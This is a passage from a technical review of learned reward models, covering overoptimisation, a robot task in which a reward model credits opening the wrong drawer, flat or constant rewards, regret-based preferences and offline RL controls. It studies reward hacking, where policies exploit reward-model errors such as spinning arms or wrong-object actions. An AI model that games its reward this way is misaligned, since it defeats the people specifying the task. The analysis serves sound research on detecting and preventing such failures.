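Aouad and colleagues tested this by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller and training reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. The highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached grew roughly with √ln M. Plain ln M fitted almost as well in several settings, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the benefit of extra comparisons diminishes sharply. They did not train policies. Their other optimisation method reweights sampled answers, an idealised version of reinforcement learning, so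 the limits for a trained policy could differ.

### When success and failure rise together

Luo and colleagues show that checking a policy's success rate during training can miss a serious failure. They trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer, using Robometer's estimate of success as the reward and leaving Robometer itself unchanged. Before this training, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and opened the drawer above it instead in another 14.1%.

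| Reward used in training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion, measured by the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The 95% intervals extend about 3 to 5 points on either side. An experimenter who looked only at the success rate would conclude that Robometer had worked. The learned policies behaved similarly on a real robot. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the initial policy, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training with true completion.

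Robometer also had high overall accuracy, but it barely distinguished successes from attempts that opened the wrong drawer. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time. But 83% of the failures were attempts that opened neither drawer far enough, and successes outscored those 91.4% of the time. The other 17% opened the wrong drawer, and successes outscored those only 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Robometer's scores apparently reflected whether a drawer was opening, but not whether it was the one the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still scored attempts that opened the middle drawer higher.

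To explain why both outcomes increased, Luo and colleagues use a known result about the policy that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. This policy gives each attempt its initial probability multiplied by exp(r / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts.

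In the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. To illustrate roughly, suppose every attempt gets the average score of its group and β is 0.5. The weights are then 3.6 for successes, 3.4 for wrong-drawer failures and 1.4 for other failures. After rescaling, successes make up 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures 23%. Training produced about 27% and 25%. A failure can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than success, as long as it scores higher than the attempts it replaces.

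The highest-scoring attempts matter more as optimisation gets harder. Luo and colleagues also scored more than 20,000 attempts by policies that started from a different initial policy, and 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were wrong-drawer failures. In a restricted version of the task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns for the policy, one optimiser showed ordinary overoptimisation. It concentrated on the highest-scoring patterns, wrong-drawer failures became dominant, and the success rate fell.

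The rule also gives experimenters an easy test to run before training. They run the initial policy, label its successes and wrong-object failures, and compare the average learned rewards. Which outcomes to compare depends on what the failure can replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube next to a similar decoy, and its policy chose a cube by position. Wrong stacks therefore mainly replaced correct ones, so they had to earn a higher average reward than correct stacks to become more common. The test predicted an increase in wrong stacks for one of three cube arrangements. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

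The test's predictions were correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It required 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But the studies cover only two simulated tasks, and the experimenter has to know which failure to look for. The test also would not have exposed Reacher's spinning arm if the arm never spun under the initial policy.

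Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward without new labels. After each simulated attempt, they moved the objects that the instruction didn't name back to their initial positions, re-rendered the images and gave them to Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer no longer earned credit, and the results were about as good as with true completion. When they re-rendered the images without moving the objects back, the wrong-object failures still increased. The repair suits this error well, but it requires a simulator during training.

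### Fresh labels on the policy's own behaviour

If the policy starts behaving in ways that the reward model's training data doesn't cover, training the reward model on labels of the new behaviour should correct its errors. Christiano and colleagues collected labels throughout the policy's training for this reason.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model. Suppose an experimenter divides training into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model and an equal share of the distance d. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final true reward is βd ln k higher than with a single round, or about 2.3βd higher for ten rounds. In this calculation, fresh labels would reduce the damage from unfamiliar behaviour but not the loss from ordinary noise, which is part of α. They did not test the prediction.

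*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for comparing the current policy's attempts with those of a reference policy. Total regret stays bounded if the two policies differ in ways informative about the remaining uncertainty. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features, and one version also assumes known dynamics. Neither assumption holds for a neural network trained on images.

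Tien and colleagues got less encouraging results when they continued training a reward model and policy that had been trained on the original pairs. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old trajectories, and trained both the reward model and the policy a little further. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

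Fresh labels may still be useful despite this result. Tien and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and each round started from a policy that had already learned the wrong behaviour. The final policy may have been poor because the reward model was still wrong, or because the policy had not recovered from its earlier training. Scoring the expert with the final reward model would help to separate these explanations. Collecting labels from the start, as Christiano and colleagues did, might also work better than correcting a policy that has already failed.

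### More and wider data

Increasing the number of preference pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%. The same increase raised success only from 4.0% to 10.0% in Reacher and from 0% to 1.3% in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, the true return also fell from −13.3 to −42.7, because the policy trained with the most data had learned to spin.

The number of trajectories rose from 40 to 324, but the same method produced them all, so they did not necessarily cover a wider range of behaviour. The Feeding model needed comparisons in which the spoon went past the mouth, and the Reacher model needed fast spins that the program marked as bad.

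Luo and colleagues similarly recommend training robot reward models on attempts that apply the right action to the wrong object. Such examples are easy to specify once someone has noticed the failure, but finding all the relevant failures beforehand is much harder. This is the main argument for also labelling what the policy does during training.

### Penalties for leaving the data

Another approach is to keep the policy close to behaviour covered by the reward model's training data. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish that data from the states and actions reached during policy training. They used its output to estimate the KL divergence between the two distributions, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the learned reward. None of the four penalty strengths helped, and performance got worse.

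The likely reason is that the classifier is also a learned model that makes errors. It stayed fixed while the policy trained, so the policy could learn unfamiliar behaviour that the classifier mistakenly accepted, and thereby exploit the penalty as well as the reward model.

Calculating the divergence from the initial policy's probabilities avoids this problem but doesn't correct the reward. In language model experiments by Gao and colleagues, penalizing this divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not increase the true reward at a given distance from the initial policy. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

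A pessimistic reward model could do better than a uniform penalty by lowering the reward only where the evidence is weak. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that, for linear rewards, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour. In Reacher, pessimism would lower the reward for fast spinning, as long as the model's uncertainty estimate reflected the lack of data on it.

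Pessimism about unfamiliar behaviour would help the drawer robot less, because its initial policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts. Luo and colleagues found that with gentler optimisation, wrong-drawer failures increased more slowly but still rose at every checkpoint as the policy moved further from its starting point.

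## Why do some learned rewards come out flat?

Some learned rewards are flat, meaning they give the same or nearly the same score to everything the policy does. Several unrelated problems in the labels or the training can cause this, and each needs a different fix. A flat curve can also be correct if people judge how well an agent acts rather than how far it has progressed in the task.

### Scores that are mostly zero

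The clearest example of a constant reward is the VLM Score baseline of Wang and colleagues. They trained a network to predict the scores, from 0 to 1, that a VLM gave to images, and the network output 0 throughout the drawer task. They think this was probably because the VLM scored most training images 0, so the network could keep its error small by always predicting 0.

Suppose 95% of the scores are 0 and 5% are 1. A network that always outputs c has an average squared error of

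0.95c² + 0.05(1 − c)².

The squared error is lowest at c = 0.05, the average score, where it is 0.0475. Always predicting 0 gives an error of 0.05, which is hardly worse. With absolute error, the best constant is 0.

A network could reduce the error to zero by recognising which images were scored 1. But only one image in twenty has that score, so the network has few examples from which to learn the difference. If the VLM gives its rare high scores to the wrong images, there may be no pattern to learn, in which case a constant is the best prediction. The policy also collects the images, so a policy that never opens the drawer produces few that merit a high score.

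The VLM could detect the drawer's progress. When Wang and colleagues asked the same model to compare images, the learned reward peaked where the drawer was furthest out. Two images that would both score 0 can differ visibly, and a comparison records that difference. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), models can usually compare alternatives more reliably than assign absolute scores.

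Another remedy is to balance the training data. If half the scores in each batch are 0 and half are 1, the best constant prediction is 0.5 and its error is 0.25, about five times as large as before. Telling the images apart then reduces the error much more. Luu and colleagues did something similar by including every rating level in each batch. Balancing only works if the VLM gives some high scores and gives them to the right images.

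### Comparisons that don't set a scale

Comparisons can produce a flat reward too, because they may determine which state scores higher but not by how much. Nie and colleagues found an extreme case when they continued training copies of one reward model on different labels. The first column of results shows how often each model gave a lower score after a permanent loss of progress. The second shows the difference between the highest and lowest scores at nine evenly spaced frames, averaged over 103 attempts.

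| Labels in continued training | Frames after a loss scored lower | Average range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 41.62% | 0.5928 |
| Comparisons within attempts only | 58.86% | 0.0021 |
| Both | 54.47% | 0.5097 |

The model trained further on comparisons alone ordered the most frames correctly, but its scores all lay between about 0.001 and 0.005. In one failed attempt, it scored 15 of the 16 frames after the loss lower than the frame before, but its scores for the whole attempt ranged only from 0.0013 to 0.0036. The measure counts any decrease, however small, so a model can do well on it even if its scores barely vary. The 58.86% is also modest, since random scores would be lower than the previous frame's about half the time.

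All the copies started from a model trained on time labels, and the copy that continued with time labels alone kept a wide range of scores, so the comparisons probably compressed a scale that already existed. The loss function suggests how this happened, and the table shows the loss for a model whose score never changes.

| Event | What the loss requires | Loss at a constant 0.6 | Loss at a constant 0.004 |
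|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Stay within 0.02 of the reference frame | 0 | 0 |
| No further progress | Don't exceed the reference | 0 | 0 |
| Loss with recovery | Fall below both reference frames by a margin | 0.01 | 0.000004 |
| Permanent loss | Fall at least 0.1 below the reference | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A constant score fully satisfies the first two requirements. The two event types they apply to made up about 70% of the event data when Nie and colleagues trained the full version of Event2Reward, though the proportion may have differed in this smaller experiment. For a loss with recovery, the required drop is normally 0.1, but it shrinks to half the lower reference score when that half is less than 0.1. At a reference score of 0.004, the required drop is only 0.002, so a flat reward near zero is barely penalized.

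After a permanent loss of progress, the score must still drop by 0.1, but the gradient only lowers the score of the frame after the loss and never raises the reference score. Because a network tends to give similar scores to similar images, lowering that frame's score probably lowers the reference too. The frame's score must then fall further to be 0.1 below the new reference. Only the stall requirement can raise a score, and only if that score is more than 0.02 below the reference. Repeated updates could therefore drive all the scores towards zero, the lowest value the model can output.

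This explanation is an inference from the formula. Letting the gradient reach the reference frames would be one test, because a permanent loss would then also push their scores up. Time labels prevent the collapse more simply, because they require scores to run from 0 to 1 over a successful attempt.

### Why the Bradley–Terry loss usually keeps clear pairs apart

The standard Bradley–Terry loss has a built-in scale, because each reward gap corresponds to a specific probability that the higher-reward item is preferred. A gap of 0.002 means a probability of 0.5005, which is a poor prediction if every label favours the same item.

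If all the labels for a pair favour A over B, training keeps pushing the two rewards apart, but more weakly as the prediction nears certainty. The gradient raises the reward for A as strongly as it lowers the reward for B, unlike the gradient of the loss used by Nie and colleagues. In 2022, Knox and colleagues fitted error-free labels with the ordinary formula, which works because scaling up the rewards makes the predictions almost certain.

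A Bradley–Terry model can still come out flat if training stops too early, if a strong penalty keeps the network's weights small, or if the labels don't give a clear winner.

### Ties and contradictory labels

Because a tie usually counts as half a vote for each item, it pulls the two rewards together. If a share t of the labels for a pair are ties and the rest favour A, then A's share of the votes is 1 − t/2, and the best-fitting gap is

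gap = ln((2 − t) / t).

The gap is 2.20 with 20% ties, 1.10 with 50% and 0.20 with 90%. Ties have the same effect as half as many flipped labels, so 20% ties shrink the gap as much as 10% flips. The gap is zero when all the labels are ties or when half the labels favour each item.

A small gap in reward between two items is correct if they are equally good, but a fault if the labeller couldn't see the difference. Knox and colleagues separated these cases by letting people answer "same" or "can't tell", then treated "same" as a tie and left out the "can't tell" answers. RL-VLM-F uses a single answer for both cases.

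Labels can also seem contradictory because the reward model's input lacks the information they were based on. RL-VLM-F, for example, makes the robot's arm transparent, so the reward cannot change while the gripper approaches a closed drawer, however many labels the VLM gives.

### A loss of 0.693 as a warning sign

A constant reward gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Its cross-entropy loss is therefore −ln 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.693 per pair, whether the labels are correct, wrong or tied. An experimenter can compare the model's loss with this number without knowing the true reward. A training loss that stays near 0.693 suggests that the reward is flat. If the training loss is much lower but the loss on held-out pairs is near 0.693, the model has probably memorised the training labels.

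The loss alone cannot show that a reward is flat. Suppose a model separates every pair by a gap of 2.2, so it is always 90% confident. Its loss is 0.105 when it is right and 2.303 when it is wrong. If it is wrong on 27% of pairs, its average loss is about 0.693, the same as a flat model's, although its rewards vary widely. The accuracy and the range of the rewards distinguish the two models. An accuracy well above 50% with a tiny range points to a collapsed scale, while an accuracy near 50% suggests that the model has learned nothing useful about the pairs.

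Ties also raise the lowest loss that any model can reach. If 30% of the pairs are ties, even a perfect model has an average loss of at least 0.21. Experimenters should therefore compute the loss separately for pairs with a clear winner.

### Grades that are too coarse

A reward can also be flat for long stretches because the model can output only a few values. RoboReward has five grades, which left its score unchanged at 73% of the steps in the benchmark of Liang and colleagues. Similarly, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *ARS* that the progress estimate of LRM, a robot reward model with 11 possible levels, did not change over 76.7% of action chunks (short runs of consecutive actions).

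Coarse levels can make a reward flat even when the robot advances steadily. If an attempt has 40 chunks and the score climbs through all 11 levels, it rises in at most 10 chunks, so at least 30, or 75%, show no change. With five levels, at least 90% would show no change.

A high share of unchanged scores may also have causes other than overly coarse grades. R²VLM, another reward model, showed no change over 79.5% of chunks, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the model repeating its early estimates. Adding more levels would help LRM, but probably not R²VLM.

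A model with discrete levels can also output the average of its levels, weighted by probability, instead of the most likely level. If it assigns a 30% probability to 0.5 and a 70% probability to 0.6, the average is 0.57, which can rise gradually as probability shifts toward higher levels. Event2Reward uses such an average over 101 levels. The values between levels are useful only if the probabilities follow progress between levels.

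Flat stretches can make a reward model look better in some tests. Hu and colleagues tested whether models give false credit when the instruction names the wrong object. One measure was the share of an attempt during which the score did not rise under the wrong instruction. LRM got 0.893, compared with 0.184 to 0.361 for the three other trained reward models. A constant score would get a perfect 1.0, so coarse levels may have helped LRM. A second measure subtracts the highest score under the wrong instruction from the final score under the right one. A constant score would get zero, while LRM averaged 0.373, so it did distinguish the instructions to some extent.

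### Judging decisions instead of rewards

The discussion so far assumes that a good reward should rise during a successful attempt. Wang and colleagues state this assumption for their curves. The assumption may be wrong if people prefer clips that show better decisions.

Knox and colleagues give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. In one clip, the car has not hit the wall yet, so it has received no penalty. In the other, the car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most people would probably prefer the second. Regret, which measures how far decisions fall short of the best available ones, explains this preference.

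To test this idea, the researchers asked people to compare clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a smaller number for each move. After removing participants who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. A model based on regret predicted held-out preferences with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for a model based on the sum of rewards and 0.69 for guessing. Even with the difference between two clips' reward sums held fixed, people tended to favour the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

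This is good evidence that people consider more than the rewards inside a clip, at least in this task. But both models predict individual choices poorly. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the observed answer a probability of about 57%, and a loss of 0.62 to about 54%. The experiment used only one simple grid, and the researchers had taught the participants exactly how the van earned and lost points. People watching a robot fold cloth may find it much harder to recognise the best action.

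### Why regret can produce a flat curve

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what the usual training method learns if people judge by regret. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return available from state s, and Q*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a and then acting as well as possible. The optimal advantage is

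A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

An action's advantage is zero if the action is optimal and negative otherwise. A segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed.

The Bradley–Terry model scores each step with a learned function, adds up the scores over each segment and compares the sums. If people judge segments by total reward, the learned function is the reward. If they judge by regret, the same data and code produce an approximation of the optimal advantage, which the experimenter may mistake for a reward.

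Suppose a drawer needs three pulls to open, and every action gets a reward of −1 until it is open. With two pulls left, V* is −2. Another pull gets −1 and leads to a state where V* is −1, so Q* is also −2 and the advantage is zero. The table shows an attempt in which the robot lets the drawer slide back once.

| Action | Pulls left afterwards | Progress | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
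| Pull | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Let the drawer slide back | 2 | 0.33 | −2 |
| Pull | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Pull | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The advantage falls at the mistake but doesn't rise during the recovery. In a perfect attempt of three pulls, it would be zero throughout. The right action still has the highest advantage in every state, because waiting scores −1 and letting the drawer slide back one step scores −2. A constant reward would give all these actions the same score.

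Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact optimal advantage as a reward preserves the best policies. For any discount factor, no policy can collect more than zero in total, and a policy that always takes an optimal action collects exactly zero. Potential-based shaping produces this same reward when the potential is the true value V*.

### Errors in a learned advantage

A learned function only approximates the advantage, so its highest value in a state may be above or below zero. Comparisons between segments of equal length also can't determine a constant added to every reward. These errors matter if an agent can loop back to an earlier state. If a loop earns a positive total, the agent can collect reward forever by repeating it. If every loop loses reward, the agent has an incentive to end the attempt.

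Knox and colleagues compared using the learned function as a reward with choosing the action it scores highest, in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the total reward of the best loop and whether the right behaviour was to finish the task together predicted which approach did better. Including zero-reward steps after the end of an attempt moved the highest score in each state closer to zero but did not fully remove the error.

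In another test on 100 grid worlds, an agent learned faster from the approximate advantage than from the true reward. A program generated all the preferences in these experiments based on regret, so the results show what happens if people judge this way. The evidence that people do judge by regret comes mainly from the delivery task.

### Reading a flat curve along an expert's attempt

If the learned function is close to the optimal advantage, a flat curve along an expert's attempt is the right result. Rescaling the curve would magnify its small errors until they filled the plot. If the scores were all exactly zero, VOC would be undefined because they would have no variation to correlate with time.

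Adding up the scores first doesn't help, because adding a constant to every step doesn't change how well the rewards fit equal-length comparisons. If training happened to add 0.1 to every step, the running total would rise steadily through a perfect attempt and have a VOC of 1.0. If it subtracted 0.1, the VOC would be −1.0.

This defence of flat curves applies best when people compare short clips that show actions. It doesn't apply to the zero output in the drawer task, which came from scores for single images. The labels in RL-VLM-F are also based on which image is closer to the goal, so a reward learned from them should rise as the drawer opens. The defence also doesn't apply when a program labels short segments by adding up their true rewards. For complete attempts that start in the same state, the two ways of judging agree if actions have predictable results, so we can't tell from those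 labels which one the labeller used.

A better test is to score several wrong actions at each point in the expert's attempt, such as letting go of the handle or pushing the drawer shut. An advantage function would score these below the expert's action, while a constant reward would give them all the same score as the expert's action. The test requires a reward model that takes the action or its result as input. Comparing the expert's attempt with clumsy ones can also work if the clumsy attempts contain clear mistakes.

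## What does a policy learn from a flat or constant reward?

A constant reward contains no information about which action is better, but training on one can still change a policy. Depending on the setup, the policy may learn to prolong its attempts, end them quickly, or imitate the recordings it trains on.

### When the agent learns by acting

Suppose every attempt lasts T steps and every step earns the same reward c. The return is then c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ) for every policy, so no policy is better than any other. Other parts of the training objective can still change the policy. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm used to train the RL-VLM-F policies, adds a bonus for acting unpredictably, so under a constant reward its best policy is the most random one.

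The constant matters more if attempts can end early. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, a 10-step attempt has a return of 9.6 and a 100-step attempt has a return of 63.4, so a positive constant trains the agent to prolong its attempts. With a reward of −1 per step, the returns are −9.6 and −63.4, so the agent learns to end them quickly.

Whether a reward of −1 per step helps depends on what ends an attempt. If only success ends it, this is a good reward for opening a drawer, because the fastest success has the highest return. But if jamming the drawer also ends the attempt, and takes 5 steps while opening it takes 60, the robot's return is −4.9 for jamming and −45.3 for opening, so it learns to jam the drawer.

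In CartPole, a constant reward is correct. The standard version gives 1 for every step and ends the attempt when the pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track, so the best policy keeps the pole up. A reward model that always outputs 1 would therefore be right, while one that always outputs −1 would train the agent to drop the pole. Both would look flat on a plot. Normalising the learned reward to a mean of zero would turn either one into zero everywhere, leaving the agent no reason to balance the pole.

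A successful policy is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is good on tasks like this. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) cites a 2020 study in which Freire and colleagues found that a constant reward of 1 or −1 is often enough to imitate policies on standard benchmarks. To remove this shortcut, Shin and colleagues made a version of CartPole in which every attempt lasts 200 steps and the pole can swing below the track.

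In one experiment, policies were trained on rewards learned from preferences, using 1,000 recorded attempts by a random controller. One policy balanced the pole for 111 steps on average, compared with 23 in the recordings. Policies trained with other preferences spun the pole clockwise for 128 steps and counter-clockwise for 190, compared with about 72 in the recordings. A constant reward could not have produced three different behaviours from the same recordings, so the differences must have come from the preferences.

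A learned reward can also be nearly flat because the true reward is flat in most states. *SLOPE* (2026) studies tasks in which the agent rarely receives any reward, and plots several reward models' predictions for states whose true reward is zero. The predictions of TD-MPC2, an existing method, were almost flat. A flat prediction is correct for these states, but the paper treats it as a failure because it doesn't guide the agent. The true reward doesn't guide the agent either until it succeeds. These reward models learn from observed rewards instead of preferences, but the example shows that an accurate reward can be of little use for learning.

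### Learning from fixed recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, the policy trains on a fixed set of recordings and makes no attempts of its own. A reward model can assign the reward for every recorded step before training.

Shin and colleagues tested how much these rewards matter on D4RL, a widely used collection of recordings from simulated tasks. They replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward, then trained policies as usual. The table shows some of their results for Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR), averaged over three seeds. The second part of most dataset names gives the quality of the policy that made the recordings.

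| Recordings | Random policy | Zero everywhere | Average everywhere | True reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1192.8 | 1152.1 | 0% |
| hopper-random | 18.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 123.3 | 0% |
| halfcheetah-medium | −285.8 | 3898.3 | 3984.4 | 4096.0 | 2.5% |
| halfcheetah-expert | −285.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | 467.8 | 0% |
| maze2d-umaze | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3% |
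| maze2d-medium | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 86.3% |

The degradation score measures how much the policy loses without the true reward:

degradation = (true-reward score − best alternative) / (true-reward score − worst alternative),

with negative values set to zero. The alternatives are the two constant rewards and the random policy. For maze2d-umaze, this gives (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5), or 87.3%. For hopper-medium it gives zero, because the policy trained on the average reward did slightly better than the one trained on the true reward.

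AWR imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to a higher return. The weight of an action is

exp((R − V) / β),

where R is the return that followed it in the recording, V is the estimated average return from that state, and β is a setting. If all rewards are zero, R and V are zero too, so every action gets a weight of 1 and AWR simply copies the recordings.

With a non-zero constant reward, the weights depend on how long the recordings last. Suppose one recording continues for 10 steps after a state and another continues for 30. With a reward of 0.1 per step, no discounting and β = 1, the returns are 1 and 3, with an average of 2. The weights are 0.37 and 2.72, so AWR imitates the longer recording about seven times as strongly. With a reward of −0.1 per step, it imitates the shorter one more strongly by the same factor.

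This probably explains the results for hopper-random. In the hopper task, a one-legged robot has to hop forward, and the attempt ends when it falls. With zero rewards, AWR copies random behaviour, which scored 29.1. The average reward favours recordings in which the robot stayed up longer, and training with it scored 129.8. Degradation is still 0% because it is calculated from only the best alternative.

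In the maze tasks, the recordings show a ball travelling to many different places, so a policy can't learn where to go by imitating them. Shin and colleagues conclude that rewards matter most when recordings are random or come from many tasks, and that a trivial reward is often enough with expert recordings. The conclusion about expert recordings is plausible, but their results support it poorly. Policies trained on expert halfcheetah recordings scored around 500 whichever reward was used, far below the roughly 4,000 reached with medium recordings. AWR evidently trained badly on the expert data, which would hide any effect of the reward.

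These controls change how to interpret the scores of learned rewards. Shin and colleagues also trained policies on rewards learned from preferences, and rescaled the results so that 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. Policies trained on one version of the learned reward scored 93.5 on maze2d-umaze and 93.6 on hopper-medium. Policies trained on the average reward, which is constant, scored about 13 in the maze and 104 on hopper. The learned reward therefore helped a lot in the maze but did worse than a constant on hopper.

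### The survival instinct

A policy trained on a bad reward can also learn to perform well by means other than imitation. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that policies trained on wrong rewards often outperformed both the policy that made the recordings and a policy that copied them.

They attribute this to pessimism. An offline algorithm can't try out an action to check its estimate of the action's value, so many algorithms assign low values to actions that lead outside the recordings. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the given reward while staying within the situations that the recordings cover. They call this tendency to stay within the recordings the survival instinct. If the reward is constant, only this tendency affects the choice of actions.

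A policy that stays within the recordings behaves well if the recordings are biased in the right way. In the hopper task, recordings stop soon after a mistake because the robot falls. Suppose every reward is zero, γ is 0.99, and the algorithm assigns a value of −10 to anything beyond the end of a recording. An action followed by a fall two steps later is worth about −9.8, while one followed by 200 recorded steps is worth about −1.3. The policy therefore learns to stay upright, and in many hopper datasets longer attempts also have higher true returns.

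Imitating the recordings doesn't have this effect, because the policy copies the mistakes too. In a small grid world, Li and colleagues recorded an agent searching for a key and ended a recording whenever the agent touched lava. A policy trained with a pessimistic algorithm reached the key with every wrong reward they tried, but a policy that imitated the recordings failed.

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms. They replaced the true reward with zero, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with its negative. On recordings in which longer attempts had higher returns, the two algorithms proven to be pessimistic generally learned good policies from all three replacements. In a few cases, these policies beat the ones trained on the true reward.

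When Li and colleagues trained on wrong rewards for the hopper and a similar walking task, they removed the steps that mark the end of an attempt. The algorithm therefore treated a fall as the edge of the data. If it had treated a fall as an ordinary ending with a value of zero, negative rewards would have encouraged falling.

The effect disappeared or weakened where the recordings lacked this bias:

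- All halfcheetah recordings have the same length, and policies trained on wrong rewards usually did no better than imitation.
- Recordings from many different policies offer many ways to stay within the data, including bad ones, so policies generally needed the true reward to do well.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. Conservative Q-Learning, one of the less robust algorithms, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the walking task, even on recordings where longer attempts clearly had higher returns.

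MetaWorld tasks can have a similar bias. For 15 of them, Li and colleagues recorded attempts by a scripted controller, adding noise to most. They labelled successful attempts as if they could continue forever and cut off failed ones after 500 steps, so a pessimistic policy had an incentive to reach the goal. With wrong rewards, the two pessimistic algorithms generally did as well as imitation or better. Opening a drawer was an exception, but there they sometimes did worse than imitation even with the true reward.

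This affects results from fixed recordings, such as the comparison of SARA with Bradley–Terry reward models on hopping, walking and kitchen tasks, where a good policy does not prove that the reward model is good. It does not undermine the RL-VLM-F results, because those policies learned by acting in the environment.

### A control for offline experiments

Both papers recommend training policies on uninformative or wrong rewards as well. Shin and colleagues used the degradation score to choose their main test tasks, with a threshold of about 20%. Li and colleagues propose a measure of how much the recordings help without the true reward:

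estimated bias = J* / max(J* − Jmin, 0).

J* approximates the best possible true return, and Jmin is the lowest true return among the policies trained on zero, random and negated rewards. If J* is 100, the estimate is 5 when Jmin is 80 and 1.25 when Jmin is 20. The estimate is infinite when Jmin equals J*.

The two measures can disagree because Shin and colleagues' degradation score uses the best alternative reward, while Li and colleagues' bias estimate uses the worst. A high degradation score means that no trivial reward leads to good performance, whereas a high bias estimate means that even a misleading reward does. The degradation score is more relevant to a learned reward model, because the question is whether the model beats a constant reward. If attempts can end early, the comparison should include both a positive and a negative constant.

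### Accurate rewards that barely differ

Language models usually receive one reward for a complete answer, so a constant reward gives long and short answers the same total. Nearly constant rewards are a more practical concern. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how fast a language model improves when its reward model ranks answers correctly but gives them similar scores.

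Their central quantity is reward variance. For a prompt x and a policy π, it is the variance of the reward over the answers that the policy itself would give:

reward variance = E[(r(x, y) − average reward)²], with y drawn from π.

Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn independently from the policy. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, whereas reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are and how often the policy gives each answer.

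Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 49.9% | 0.8 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly, but its reward variance is only 0.00027 because it gives the two common answers nearly the same reward. Model 2 wrongly ranks B above C, but its reward variance is 0.25.

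In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The gradient for an answer's number is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. For answer B, this is 0.0023 with Model 1 and 0.25 with Model 2. Training on Model 2 therefore shifts probability from A to B about 110 times as fast at first, and the true reward quickly approaches 0.8. Training on Model 1 could reach a true reward of 1.0 if it ran for long enough.

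Razin and colleagues prove a general limit. The time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts and the variance is for the initial policy. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. It holds because a low variance makes the gradient small, and also makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't suddenly grow.

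The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, but real training estimates gradients from sampled answers. The proof also gives only a lower limit on training time, so high reward variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

For the simple kind of policy above, Razin and colleagues prove that learning can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if that model scores one good answer far above all the others. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast learning and others to slow learning. With best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the ranking, a perfectly accurate model is always optimal.

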